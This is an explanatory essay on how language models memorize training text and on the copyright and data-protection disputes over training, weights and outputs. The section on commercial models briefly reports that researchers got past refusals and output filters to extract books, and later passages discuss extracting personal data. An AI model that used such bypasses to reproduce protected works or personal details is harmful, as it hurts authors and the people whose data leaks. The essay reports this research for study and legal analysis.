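Even so, a model may never output much of what it has memorized. In their later study, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have seen. Apart from quotations of older texts, no 50-token passage in the newer book had a $q$ above about $10^{-21}$. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because those passages were too probable for predictability alone to explain. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that someone could reliably generate within 100,000 tries. At a thousand tries a second, reliably generating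 a passage with a $q$ of $10^{-21}$ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

### Why averages mislead

Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Both can be true because 0.6% is an average, and memorization can vary widely between books. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 books of equal length and memorizes six of them completely and nothing of the other 994. It has memorized 0.6% of the text, the same as a model that memorized 0.6% of every book. But six authors would have a strong complaint about the first model, and perhaps nobody would about the second.

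The evidence does not support the general claims that memorization is a rare bug, as AI companies have argued by citing low averages, or that models store every book, as some authors suing those companies say. Finding out whether a model kept a particular book requires testing that model on that book.

### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to closed models usually train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and often add filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They tried 13 books and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

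The researchers recovered at most 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the unmodified opening request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers also chose settings for all four models to avoid output filters, and in early runs they had to work around a Gemini safeguard against reciting copyrighted text. Claude also produced more than 94% of three other books, including *1984*. But most of the experiments yielded 10% or less, and a novel from July 2025, too new for any of the models to have seen, yielded nothing.

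These numbers don't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They also don't measure how much each model memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which might mean that it had memorized little of the rest or only that its safeguards worked better. The difference doesn't matter to a reader who wants a free copy of the book, but it does to someone worried about the weights leaking.

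### What raises memorization

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models emit more memorized text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. Repetition makes sense as a cause because each time a passage comes up in training, the software adjusts the weights to make it more likely. A larger model also has more weights in which to store details.

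Models probably memorize so much of famous books because people quote them all over the web. A developer that collects one copy of *Harry Potter* may also collect parts of it thousands of times. A model can even memorize a quoted passage from a book that its developer never collected. In the 200-book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They could extract only a few short parts, such as lines the book quotes from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which are all over the internet.

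Developers can therefore reduce memorization at the data collection stage by deleting duplicates, but this doesn't eliminate it. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, and both emitted slightly more memorized text than the ordinary versions. Other training choices also affect memorization. Meta trained several generations of Llama on Books3, and the newer ones generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. Researchers don't fully understand why models memorize some passages and not others.

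### Three descriptions of the weights

People who argue about memorization tend to describe the weights in one of three ways. The first compares them to a stored file. This is accurate in that the weights contain memorized passages. Llama 3.1 70B can produce *Harry Potter* on a computer with no internet connection, so the text must come from the weights. But the weights don't hold the text in the format of a file, and the comparison is wrong for most books, which the model can't reproduce at all.

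The second description is lossy compression, the method that makes a JPEG photo smaller by throwing away detail. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had compressed 100 terabytes of images, about two billion of them, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, so the model can't have kept most of them in any recognizable form. The comparison is sound as computer science, since a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. But a JPEG loses detail fairly evenly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* quotes Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann, who suggest picturing the model as a blurry photo in which some parts are perfectly sharp.

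The third description, which AI companies prefer in court, is that the weights hold only statistical patterns. This describes well what Llama 3.1 70B kept of *Sandman Slim*. When researchers gave the model the book's opening sentences, it wrote a different story about the same hero, whose name wasn't in the prompt. The description is also literally true of *Harry Potter*, because a probability for the next token is a statistical pattern, but a pattern that makes one continuation overwhelmingly likely for 304 pages amounts to the book.

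The disagreement is partly about words. Hayes and colleagues wrote that models don't "contain" bit-for-bit copies of their training data, while *Probabilistic "Copies"* defends the word "store". A. Feder Cooper is an author of both, and the two statements are compatible. The sharp-and-blurry photo seems the best of these analogies, as long as it describes particular passages in particular models. Whether a sharp part is legally a copy is a separate question.

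### Does the prompt supply the text?

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that extraction is weaker evidence about what the weights contain than it seems. Researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by prompting it with other passages from the book, so they supplied knowledge of the book themselves. The paper compares this to reconstructing what a person is looking at from a brain scan. The scan contains information about the picture, but a separate program, trained on many other images, has to fill in the rest, and nobody would say that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

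The objection holds for some experiments. In one method, researchers search for any prompt, however odd, that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But it also worked for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained, so a successful search doesn't show that the model memorized the sentence.

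The same kind of comparison answers the objection for the better experiments. If 50 tokens of a book were enough to supply the next 50, the method would work on books the model had never seen. Cooper and colleagues tried it on four books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, and apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to their threshold of 0.1%. The brain-scan comparison also fails, because in extraction the model under test writes the text itself, with no second program to fill in the gaps. The prompt for *Harry Potter* was only part of the book's first line, which can't have supplied the other 300 pages.

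Haviv and colleagues make another, stronger comparison, to an encrypted PDF, which they say is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, even though all the information is there. The key to *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is a few words that anyone can type. But for more than half of *The Da Vinci Code*, the model has memorized text that nobody can practically extract by repeated sampling. New methods may change that, as they have several times since 2020, and a developer can't take back weights it has already published.

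## Copyright across acquisition, training, the model and its outputs

Copyright gives authors control over copying their work and offering it to the public, with exceptions that differ between countries. An AI developer may copy a novel at several points. It downloads the file, makes more copies while preparing the data and training the model, and may end up with some of the text in the model's weights. Its service may then repeat a chapter to a user. An author can sue over any of these, and the developer can win on one and lose on another. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, and most of them are about training.

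### Acquisition

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes Claude over the books it had gathered. In a 2025 ruling, a federal judge in California treated getting the books and training on them as separate acts. Anthropic had bought and scanned some of the books, and the judge accepted both the scanning and the training as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded pirated copies to build a permanent library, and the judge held that this was infringement whatever the company did with the files later. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) reviewed the US cases in a judgment against the music company Suno, and quoted the judge's description of such piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing".

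Anthropic then settled for at least $1.5 billion, as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports, and the court approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. The payment came to roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models, and it left authors free to sue over outputs.

An acquisition claim is fairly easy to prove, because download records can show the copying and nobody has to examine the model. But it doesn't get authors paid for training. Under the *Bartz* ruling, a developer that buys a used paperback for $5 and scans it owes the author nothing more, so the author has no acquisition claim even if the model can recite the book.

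Judges also disagree about how much a pirated source matters. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same court soon afterwards, Meta had taken books from a shadow library, a website that offers pirated books. The judge refused to treat this as decisive, because the fair use test determines whether the copying was lawful and a court can't start by assuming that it wasn't.

The Munich court took a position between the two, counting the bypassing of a technical protection heavily against fair use but not treating it as an automatic bar. Suno had copied songs from YouTube by defeating a "rolling cipher", which hides the address of the audio file and keeps changing it. A US statute forbids bypassing measures that control access to a work. Suno argued that the cipher controls only copying, since anyone can listen on YouTube, but the court followed several US trial courts that had ruled otherwise.

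### Training

Developers usually admit that they copied the works in their training data, so the dispute is about whether the copying was legal. In the United States, a judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of the work the developer used; and the effect on the work's market. A use that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which favors the developer.

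The judge in *Kadrey* found the training highly transformative, because people use a language model for many kinds of tasks, whereas they read the authors' books for entertainment or education. He focused mostly on market harm and described three ways training could cause it. The model could reproduce the books, so that people read them there. Training without payment could prevent a market in training licenses from developing. The model could also fill the market with books that don't copy any particular author's work but still compete with human authors.

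The plaintiffs lost on the first argument because even prompts designed to extract their books never produced more than 50 words from them. This fits the later finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The second argument also failed. The judge took the third seriously and wrote that training without permission would generally be illegal, but Meta won because the plaintiffs had brought no evidence of lost sales. The *Bartz* judge rejected the third kind of harm because he thought a model's outputs had to damage the market for a specific book, and that general competition was not enough.

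A US appeals court has since ruled against a developer, ROSS, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), an opinion dated September 29, 2026. ROSS built an AI search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters runs a rival service, Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff used thousands of headnotes to write the questions.

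ROSS's users never saw Westlaw's headnotes, because the product answered questions by quoting judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and couldn't generate new text. The court still held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS's advertisements compared the two services, and some law firms switched. The infringement therefore happened entirely in making the training data, and it didn't matter whether the weights had memorized anything.

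Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea, since owning the words would then mean owning the idea. The objection has some force, because a headnote has to state one point of law accurately and usually follows the court's own language. But the trial judge chose the 2,243 headnotes because the memo questions closely matched their wording and differed from that of the opinions, which suggests there was more than one way to put the point.

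It's unclear how far the ruling reaches. The developer of a general chatbot can argue that its product serves a different purpose from a novel. A company that trains on songs to sell songs has a weaker argument, and the *Kadrey* judge also thought a model trained to produce works like its training data is less transformative.

The EU has no general fair use doctrine, but it has a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and other information. A developer may copy works for this purpose if it has lawful access to them and the rightsholder hasn't reserved the right. A novelist in the EU therefore has to object in advance, whereas US law requires the developer to justify the copying afterwards. Bypassing a technical barrier can also matter more in the EU, because a developer without lawful access can't use the exception.

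Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice before it rules, considered whether the mining exception covers the training of language models. In the opinion of November 3, 2026, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) accepts that training involves copying. EU law limits all copyright exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. In Szpunar's view, this test doesn't prevent the mining exception from applying to training.

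The opinion may not settle much about training, however. The publisher Like Company had sued in Hungary over how Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on them, so he advised the court to dismiss the training questions as hypothetical. He also warned that some of his views on those questions were provisional.

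### The model

Until late 2025, courts paid little attention to whether a model is itself a copy of the works in its training data. Some early US plaintiffs argued that a model infringes simply because the developer trained it on their works, and judges rejected this. A memorization claim is narrower, because it requires proof that a particular work is stored in the weights. No US court had ruled on such a claim when *Probabilistic "Copies"* came out in 2026.

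Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights don't store them. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the regional court in Munich held that ChatGPT's model did contain copies of song lyrics, which had appeared in its outputs. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers.

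The two results conflict less than they seem to. Getty's claim covered a large collection of photographs, while GEMA chose particular lyrics that ChatGPT would repeat. Models memorize some works almost completely and most works hardly at all, so both courts could be right about the facts in front of them. OpenAI's case is under appeal (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026), and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

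*Probabilistic "Copies"*, by the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, predicts how US courts will answer the question. Lemley and Cooper think that judges will ask what the model can do in practice, and will find that it contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented the defendants in some of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.)

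On this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*. *The Da Vinci Code* is a harder case because the model has memorized far more of it than people can reliably extract.

The test fits what matters to most authors, since text that nobody can get out of a model doesn't replace a sale. But it also makes a file's legal status depend on how well other people can extract text from it. If somebody publishes a better extraction method in 2028, weights that a developer released in 2024 could become an infringing copy although nobody has changed them. The answer could also depend on whether the test assumes the skill of an ordinary user or a researcher, and on whether a filter blocks the text.

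The Munich court's approach is more stable but much broader. In *Suno*, it held that a model can contain a copy even if retrieving the work requires special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. If retrieval is difficult, the public may have no access to the work, but the copy still exists.

Other scholars, including Haviv and colleagues, want to keep memorization out of copyright. The argument is that researchers' tests for memorization don't match the legal question. The tests can count common phrases that copyright doesn't protect as memorized, and they can miss a close imitation in different words. An author who loses sales to a model loses them because of its outputs, and can sue over those.

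Enforcing copyright against outputs works reasonably well for a closed model, where one company runs the service and can control what it produces. It works badly for open weights, because users generate the outputs on private computers that the author can't see. If the weights file is not a copy of the work, the author may have no one they can practically sue.

### Outputs

Claims about outputs are the most similar to ordinary copyright cases, because a judge can compare the output with the original. US judges have let such claims proceed against OpenAI and Microsoft where the plaintiffs alleged that outputs were substantially similar to their works. They have rejected the broader claim that everything a model produces infringes the books it was trained on.

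It still has to be decided who made the copy, since the user typed the request but the provider's system wrote the answer. The user is responsible if the provider is like the owner of a photocopier, but the provider is responsible if it is like a publisher.

Retrieval makes the provider's role easier to see, because the answer draws on an identifiable document. Szpunar thinks the Court of Justice should decide this part of Like Company's case. He found no evidence that the company's articles had trained Gemini, but he presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer users' questions. EU law gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their articles, and he treats retrieval as such a use. He analyzes the answer that the user reads separately from the copies made while the system fetches an article, which may or may not be lawful depending on the circumstances. Law360's *AI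 Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* summarizes the opinion as suggesting that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright.

A publisher can have a good claim about outputs even when it has none about training, and it doesn't need to prove memorization. Hong reported for Courthouse News that a judge at the hearing pressed Google about memorization anyway. Google's lawyer conceded that nobody can completely rule it out in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

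The questioning had led Guadamuz (2026) to worry, in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, that Szpunar might blur the line between what goes into a model and what comes out, but the opinion kept the two separate.

### GEMA v. Suno

Suno, a US company, sells a service that turns a written request into a song. GEMA sued it in Munich in January 2025 over six well-known compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly in GEMA's favor and found separate infringements in the training, the model, the offer of the service and the outputs.

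Nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs. To show that the model had kept them, GEMA's employees and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s", without specifying melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 4 times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", 8 times for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos". The judges listened to the results in court, compared the scores and recognized all six songs. The output for "Atemlos", for example, had the same key and tempo as the original and a nearly identical melody in the chorus.

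For each song, GEMA gave the court only the output that showed the copying most clearly. Suno produces two recordings for every prompt, so the "Atemlos" exhibit may be the clearest of 352 recordings. The court didn't think this mattered, because GEMA had used identical prompts rather than steering the model toward the song by trial and error, and because a match that runs through the verse, chorus and bridge isn't a coincidence.

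That seems right about coincidence, but Suno also argued that the lyrics themselves push the model toward the tune, since their syllables and stresses shape the rhythm. The court answered that the same words fit many melodies, and it refused to appoint an expert. GEMA could have tested the point directly by entering the lyrics of songs too new for Suno to have trained on and checking whether their melodies came out. Researchers have used this kind of control to test extraction from books. The court did have some independent evidence from a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, which found that Suno's model would produce music close to a famous song even when the prompt was nonsense that only sounded like the song's lyrics.

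Suno also said that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that the case concerned six songs, not all the training data.

#### Why the model was a copy

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with the help of a device. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which lacks much of the original sound but is still a copy, and to a kind of JPEG that scatters an image's information through the whole file. Suno objected that no "parameter player" exists to play a song from the weights. The court thought none was necessary, because a user could hear the songs through Suno's own service.

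The mining exception didn't help Suno. The court divided the process into preparing the data, training the model and using it. It held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare works for analysis, but not a copy that stays in the model, because that copy serves no further analysis. This is compatible with Szpunar's opinion. A developer could rely on the exception for the copying that training requires and still be liable for copies that remain in the weights.

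The court also stated more broadly that the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology. Taken literally, this could rule out most unlicensed training in Germany, because developers can reduce memorization but not eliminate it. However, the court noted elsewhere in the judgment that not all models memorize their training data, so a higher court may well narrow the statement.

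#### Why the training was unlawful

Suno trained its models in the United States, so the Munich judges applied US law to the training and assessed the four fair use factors. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because in those cases the models hadn't given users any substantial part of the books. Suno's outputs served the same purpose as the originals, since people listen to both. Suno had also copied whole recordings of highly creative works.

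On market harm, the court reasoned that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, so the harm would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a recognizable copy. But the harm depends more on how many visitors type in the lyrics of an existing song. If 10,000 people did so once each, a rate of one in 176 would produce about 57 copies. The court had evidence that this was common, including YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, but no count of how many visitors did it.

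GEMA made no claim under US law about the outputs, but the Munich court used them as evidence in deciding whether the training was lawful. A US judge might consider outputs and training separately. The *Bartz* judge wrote that the authors could bring a different case if Claude's outputs ever infringed, which could mean that the remedy for an infringing output is a claim about that output. US courts don't have to follow the Munich court's reading of US law.

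#### Who made the songs

The court held that Suno, not the user, had produced the copies. Suno chose the training data, designed the model and trained it, and the prompts did not specify the music. The court rejected a comparison with services that record internet radio, where the user who orders the recording counts as its maker. It also refused Suno the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely store what their users upload. The outcome might have been different if GEMA had changed its prompts step by step to draw out the melody.

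GEMA claimed that Suno had infringed the right to make the songs "available" to the public, which covers works people can get at a time of their choosing. The court rejected this because someone who may need 176 prompts to get a song can't get it whenever they like. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public, which doesn't have that condition.

#### What the court ordered

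The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in its models in Germany, offering them to the German public through its service, and producing and distributing versions like those in the case. Each breach is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, in an amount not yet set. The disclosure and damages orders don't cover "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", because only two of the three writers of those songs had signed agreements with GEMA about AI.

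The court didn't order Suno to destroy its models, but to comply, Suno would have to license the songs, remove them from the weights (which may be difficult) or withdraw the models from Germany. The judgment was not final when it appeared, and Suno could appeal. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the four bans only if it puts up security of €150,000 for each.

### When the training happens abroad

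Copyright law is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place usually governs it. This makes the choice of stage especially important outside the United States. Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas on a German novelist's book. US law governs the training, so the company can raise a fair use defense. If the company keeps the weights on a server in Frankfurt, and the weights contain the book, the novelist also has a claim under German law. If the weights stay in Texas, the novelist can still challenge outputs that reach readers in Germany.

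In *Getty*, Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It relied instead on a rule against importing infringing copies, which applied only if the model itself was a copy. The High Court held that it wasn't, so that claim failed. Even a win on appeal wouldn't settle whether training in the UK is lawful, which is one of the gaps covered in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

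In *Suno*, the model and the outputs came under German law because Suno's service used edge servers in Germany, computers placed close to users so that songs start quickly. The court applied US copyright law to the training, which qualifies the description in Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* of the judgment as the first in Europe to hold that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. The court could hear the claim over training only because a German statute lets collecting societies, but not an individual novelist, bring all their claims against one infringer before the same court. The lawmakers of the 1960s were thinking of organizers who put on unlicensed concerts in one town after another.

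A developer can also easily escape a claim about the weights. After the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer kept weights on German servers. The court disregarded this because it came too late and Suno hadn't signed a binding promise to stop. Another developer could keep its weights abroad from the start. That would help less against a claim about outputs, because the song still reaches a listener in Germany, whose device makes a temporary copy there.

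### The choices side by side

Which authors have a claim also depends on the stage. Anyone whose work the developer copied can bring a claim about acquisition or training. Claims about the weights and outputs mostly help authors of famous works, because models tend to memorize those works. If courts locate the infringement in the weights, a little-known novelist may have no claim, while J. K. Rowling could have one against every company that hosts the model.

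| Stage | What the author must prove | Main defense | Usual remedy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer took the work from a pirate source or bypassed a barrier | Fair use, though judges disagree about pirated sources | Payment for each work and destruction of the files | The country where the developer copied the files |
| Training | The developer copied the work to train the model, which it usually admits | Fair use in the US, the mining exception in the EU | Damages, or a ban on further training with the work | The country where the training took place |
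| Weights | The model has memorized this particular work | The weights hold only patterns, or nobody can easily extract the work | An order to stop storing the work, which may mean changing or withdrawing the model | Germany, where the weights are on a server there; the High Court rejected the claim in England, and US courts haven't decided |
| Deployment | The service gives the public access to the work | The provider supplies only a tool, and the user causes any copying | An order to stop offering the work through the service | The country where the service has its users |
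| Outputs | An output is recognizably the author's work | The user made the copy, or the output is too different | Damages and a ban on similar outputs, which a filter might achieve | The country where users receive the output |

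## Privacy across collection, the model and its outputs

Copyright claims about a model depend on whether its weights contain a copy of a work. The equivalent question in privacy law is whether the weights contain personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A home address is personal data even if anyone can look it up, and so is a false statement about a named person. A company needs a legal basis to hold personal data, and people can ask the company to show them their data, correct it and, in some circumstances, erase it. These rules don't apply to anonymous information.

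Information is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by any means that the company or others are reasonably likely to use. Model weights are a hard case. A weights file has no entry for any individual, but researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from models.

### Is a model personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that language models store no personal data. Its example is a German sentence accusing a woman named Mia Müller of lying. A model handles her name as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training teaches it how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü". The authority regards this as a pattern in the German language, not information about her. It contrasts the tokens with data the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as exam answers and vehicle identification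 numbers, which each point to a particular person. Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The argument that a model holds no personal data because it stores only numbers standing for small pieces of text would apply to any computer file. A digital medical record is stored as numbers too, and that doesn't make it anonymous. Whether a model holds personal data depends on whether the pieces can be put back together as information about a person, and GPT-2 once produced a person's full name, address and phone number.

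The authority's other argument is better. Under the Court's case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate time, money and labor. The authority says that extraction takes expertise, that researchers need the training data to confirm that an output is real, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may break German law. It also discounts the $200 figure for extracting thousands of examples from ChatGPT, because that covers the queries but not the researchers' time. These points fairly describe research on a whole dataset, but someone who wants one person's phone number can check the answer by calling the number, without the training data.

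The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a middle position in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about people in its training data, as when a developer fine-tunes a model to imitate someone's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

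1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
2. that the model's answers would reveal such data, whether or not the user was looking for it

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the data, so a model that memorizes almost nothing on average can still fail by memorizing one person's details. The result also depends on who has access. A model might pass while only a company's employees can use it, then fail once the company publishes its weights. An output filter helps reduce the second likelihood but not the first. Testing a model shows only whether it resists the attacks included in the test.

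The Board gave no number for "insignificant". Suppose a model reveals a certain person's phone number once in every 10,000 requests for it. A colleague who asks twice will almost certainly not get it, but someone who runs a script that asks 10,000 times probably will. Anyone can write such a script, so the second case seems the right one to judge by, at least for a model that is open to the public.

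The Board's opinion guides national regulators, who decide each case themselves. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, has moved in the same direction. Announcing a consultation on AI models, the office stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

California's legislators had the same argument while drafting AB 1008, an amendment to the state's consumer privacy law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* (2024) records that the bill originally listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist. Industry groups objected that weights are only mathematical values and contain no personal data. The bill's author replied that a language model works like a compressed file, so a business could sell personal information by packing it into a model. The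 final wording instead covers "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The law took effect on January 1, 2025.

The new wording leaves the status of the weights open. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis by Francis, Do and Gray for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the law doesn't define "system", which could mean the whole service and not only the model. On that reading, a company with a good enough filter might have a system that can't output personal information, even though the weights haven't changed. The filter would stop people who use the service from getting that information, but not someone who steals the weights.

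The technology lawyer David Rosenthal thinks that whether a model contains personal data depends on the people who write the prompts and see the outputs. On this view, a model could contain personal data for someone who asks it about a neighbor, but not for a bank that uses it to summarize contracts.

### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Data would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. A company hosting a model might have argued that it couldn't identify anyone from the weights, even if some of its users could. But the position the member states agreed on October 21, 2026, keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament still had to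 settle its own position before it could negotiate with them, and in early October its camps were far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

The same package would also make it easier to train on personal data. A company that doesn't have people's consent usually relies on a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against those people's interests. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says that under the member states' text the company's interest would generally outweigh theirs whenever it uses personal data "in the context of AI". White describes the text more mildly, as clarifying the legal ground and the need for safeguards. Even by noyb's account, people would keep a right to opt out in specific cases.

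Courts may allow much of this training anyway. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, holding that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest. If that approach prevails, people in the EU will rarely win complaints about collection or training, so it will matter more whether they have rights over the model's weights.

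The proposal seems to assume that models can hold personal data. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission's version would have companies consider protections for data "residually retained" in an AI system or model. That is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that models store no personal data.

### What each answer means in practice

| | Hamburg DPA: weights hold no personal data | EDPB: this model's weights hold personal data | California: the system can output personal information |
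|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Covers inputs and outputs | Also covers what the weights hold about the person | Covers at least the outputs |
| Correction | Applies to the output | Also applies to the weights | Applies at least to the outputs |
| Erasure | Blocking the output may be enough | Blocking the output may not be enough | Blocking the output is probably enough |
| Company that downloads the model | May store it freely, and answers for its own inputs and outputs | Should check whether the developer trained it lawfully | Unsettled |

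Giving people access to their data is difficult once a model's weights count as personal data. A company can't look anyone up in the weights, so it would have to prompt the model about the person and then work out which answers came from the training data and which the model made up. Correction is also difficult, because a model may store the same fact in several places, so a fix that works for one kind of question can fail for another. Francis and colleagues quote a European regulators' task force on ChatGPT, which said companies can't use "technical impossibility" as an excuse for breaking the GDPR.

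The choice matters most for erasure. OpenAI already lets people ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers, and if only outputs count, this can be enough. If the weights count, the data is still there behind the filter. The filter also needs a list of what to block, so the company has to keep the very details that the person asked it to erase. The legislative analysis of AB 1008 accepts filtering as a way to comply, along with leaving the person's data out of training and altering the model. (Whether altering a model really removes the data is a separate technical problem.)

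In the Hamburg data protection authority's view, a company that downloads another developer's model can store it on a server without raising any data protection issue. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, only the developer is responsible. The authority still advises such companies to add filters against extraction, which is hard to reconcile with its position that the model contains no personal data.

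If a model retains personal data, the EDPB expects the company using it to have checked that the developer didn't train it unlawfully, for example on data from a breach, and to know whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check should be. But few developers of open-weight models adequately explain where their training data came from. Many companies could do little more than search for past rulings, so the first ruling against a popular open model could cause problems for everyone who runs it.

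A regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. But if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the EDPB says the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation, although the regulator can still punish the developer for the unlawful training. This gives developers a good reason to prevent memorization, but it also means a company could build a lasting business on data it had no right to use.

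### Harms that need no memorization

Some privacy harms don't depend on what the weights retain. The settlement over Clearview AI's scraping of photos was about collection, so the parties didn't have to argue about what a model had memorized. The harm continues when the system is used. Curl and Rozenshtein note that US police had run nearly a million Clearview searches by 2023. A person can become a suspect because of a photo that a friend posted. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have each fined the company at least €20 million.

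Scraping text to train a language model is harder to judge, because the developer usually isn't trying to find out about anyone in particular. The EDPB wants regulators to consider whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, which depends partly on whether they put it online themselves and whether they know it is there. A developer can improve its case by skipping websites that object to scraping, letting people opt out in advance, or replacing names and email addresses with fake ones. The last measure seems especially worthwhile, since a model can learn to write a good email without learning anyone's real address.

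#### Inference

A model can also infer private facts that a text doesn't state. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments written by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, age, sex and income. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Hook turns, a way of turning across traffic, are common in Melbourne, so the model infers that the user lives there. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. Anonymizing the comments with a commercial tool reduced its accuracy but left many of the inferences possible.

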